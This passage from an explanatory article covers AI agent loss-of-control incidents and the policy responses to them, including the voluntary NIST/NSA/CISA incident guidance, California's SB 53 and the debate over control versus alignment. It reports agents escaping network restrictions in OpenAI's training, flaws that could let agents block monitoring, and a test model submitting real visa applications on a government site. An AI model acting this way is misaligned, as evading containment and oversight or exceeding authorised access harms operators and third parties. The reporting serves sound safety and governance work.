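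Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents prevent monitoring of hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

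These measures are evidence that a leading company will give up some useful access after a failure. The internet ban is more significant than the 11 days because, while it lasts, it could make training for some tasks harder. But OpenAI acted only after agents had escaped. It also decided for itself when to restart, and announced the restart about three weeks later, on 23 October. The ban applies to training, whereas many customers want agents because they can use the internet.

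### The October guidance and what is binding

On 16 October three US agencies, NIST (the national standards institute), NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which gives advice on preventing and handling such incidents. "Super intelligence" is the federal term for AI in general. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on isolating models during tests.

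The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. The definition extends beyond hacking to actions such as moving physical equipment or money without authorisation.

Several of the ten practices resemble the limits that Stix and colleagues propose. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving agents only the access their tasks require and designing security on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. They also advise developers to check that containment works before restarting agents after an incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that developers should start or resume work only when their leaders are satisfied with the risk. Those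 leaders are then responsible for the decision, but they may be under pressure to release a product.

All ten practices are voluntary. Developers must still obey existing laws, including any duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They can choose whether to give NIST and the NSA further information about control incidents and near misses. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* likewise describes the guidance as a starting point that creates no new legal duty to report.

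The White House has used stronger language. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes its response to an incident that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model under test could not load a practice copy of a government form, so it found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and asked a senior Pentagon official to design a disclosure process. This demand is not a law, though it can put pressure on companies that want government contracts.

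Some binding rules do mention loss of control. Stix and colleagues point to California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law that requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". As enacted, the law counts a loss of control as such an incident only if it causes death or injury, so the attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified on that ground. In the European Union, developers can sign a code of practice to help show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The code requires signatories to assess and reduce the risk of losing control.

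Neither the California law nor the October guidance legally limits what an agent may access. Responsibility also remains unclear when one company builds a model, another connects it to tools and a third uses it. NIST's 2 November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as a subject for future work.

People outside these companies have little say. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies do advise developers to accept reports from affected outsiders and coordinate with them, but the guidance is voluntary, so victims can't use it to force developers to do either.

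Small organisations may also struggle to follow the guidance. Eurasia Review notes that independent evaluations and secure records are expensive and that standards that only the largest laboratories can meet would leave smaller teams less able to find and report dangerous failures. Shared testing facilities and common report forms could reduce the cost.

### Would narrow access be enough without alignment?

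For present systems, Kapoor and Narayanan have a strong case for putting extra money into control rather than alignment. Limits on access can work even if nobody understands why an agent misbehaves, and they reduce the harm from errors unrelated to its goals.

Stix and colleagues agree that these limits are useful now, but doubt they will be enough for much more capable systems. Such systems might persuade people to loosen the limits, or get past them in ways nobody has foreseen. On this view, developers will eventually need both good barriers and systems that don't try to exceed their access. But Stix and colleagues don't think alignment alone would be enough either, because a system with the right goals could still malfunction.

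OpenAI's experience in September gives some support to both concerns. The agent got past its network restrictions even though, according to IANS, the training signal correctly penalised the behaviour.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires that people can change their goals, notice what is happening and respond effectively, and that the parts of a system work towards sufficiently similar ends. People can therefore lose control of something they care about without any AI system gaining control of it. If the port's agent keeps burying medicines under other cargo, the port is failing the hospitals that need the medicines, even if the agent stays within its permissions.

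The same definition allows for success without complete control over AI. Chin and colleagues argue that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about, such as a reliable food supply, without directly controlling every AI system. For example, a country with several independent ports and a reserve of medicines could tolerate one badly behaved agent.

Restricting access works best when the job doesn't require the harmful actions. The port's agent can plan the unloading without editing bookings, so the port loses little by denying it that access. An agent that buys a country's food is harder to restrict because it has to sign large contracts, and signing the wrong ones could cause a shortage. The government could cap the size of each contract or require a second signature, but any limit tight enough to rule out a shortage might also stop the agent from buying enough food after a bad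 harvest. If the government wanted the agent to act alone in such an emergency, it would have to rely on the agent's objective being right.
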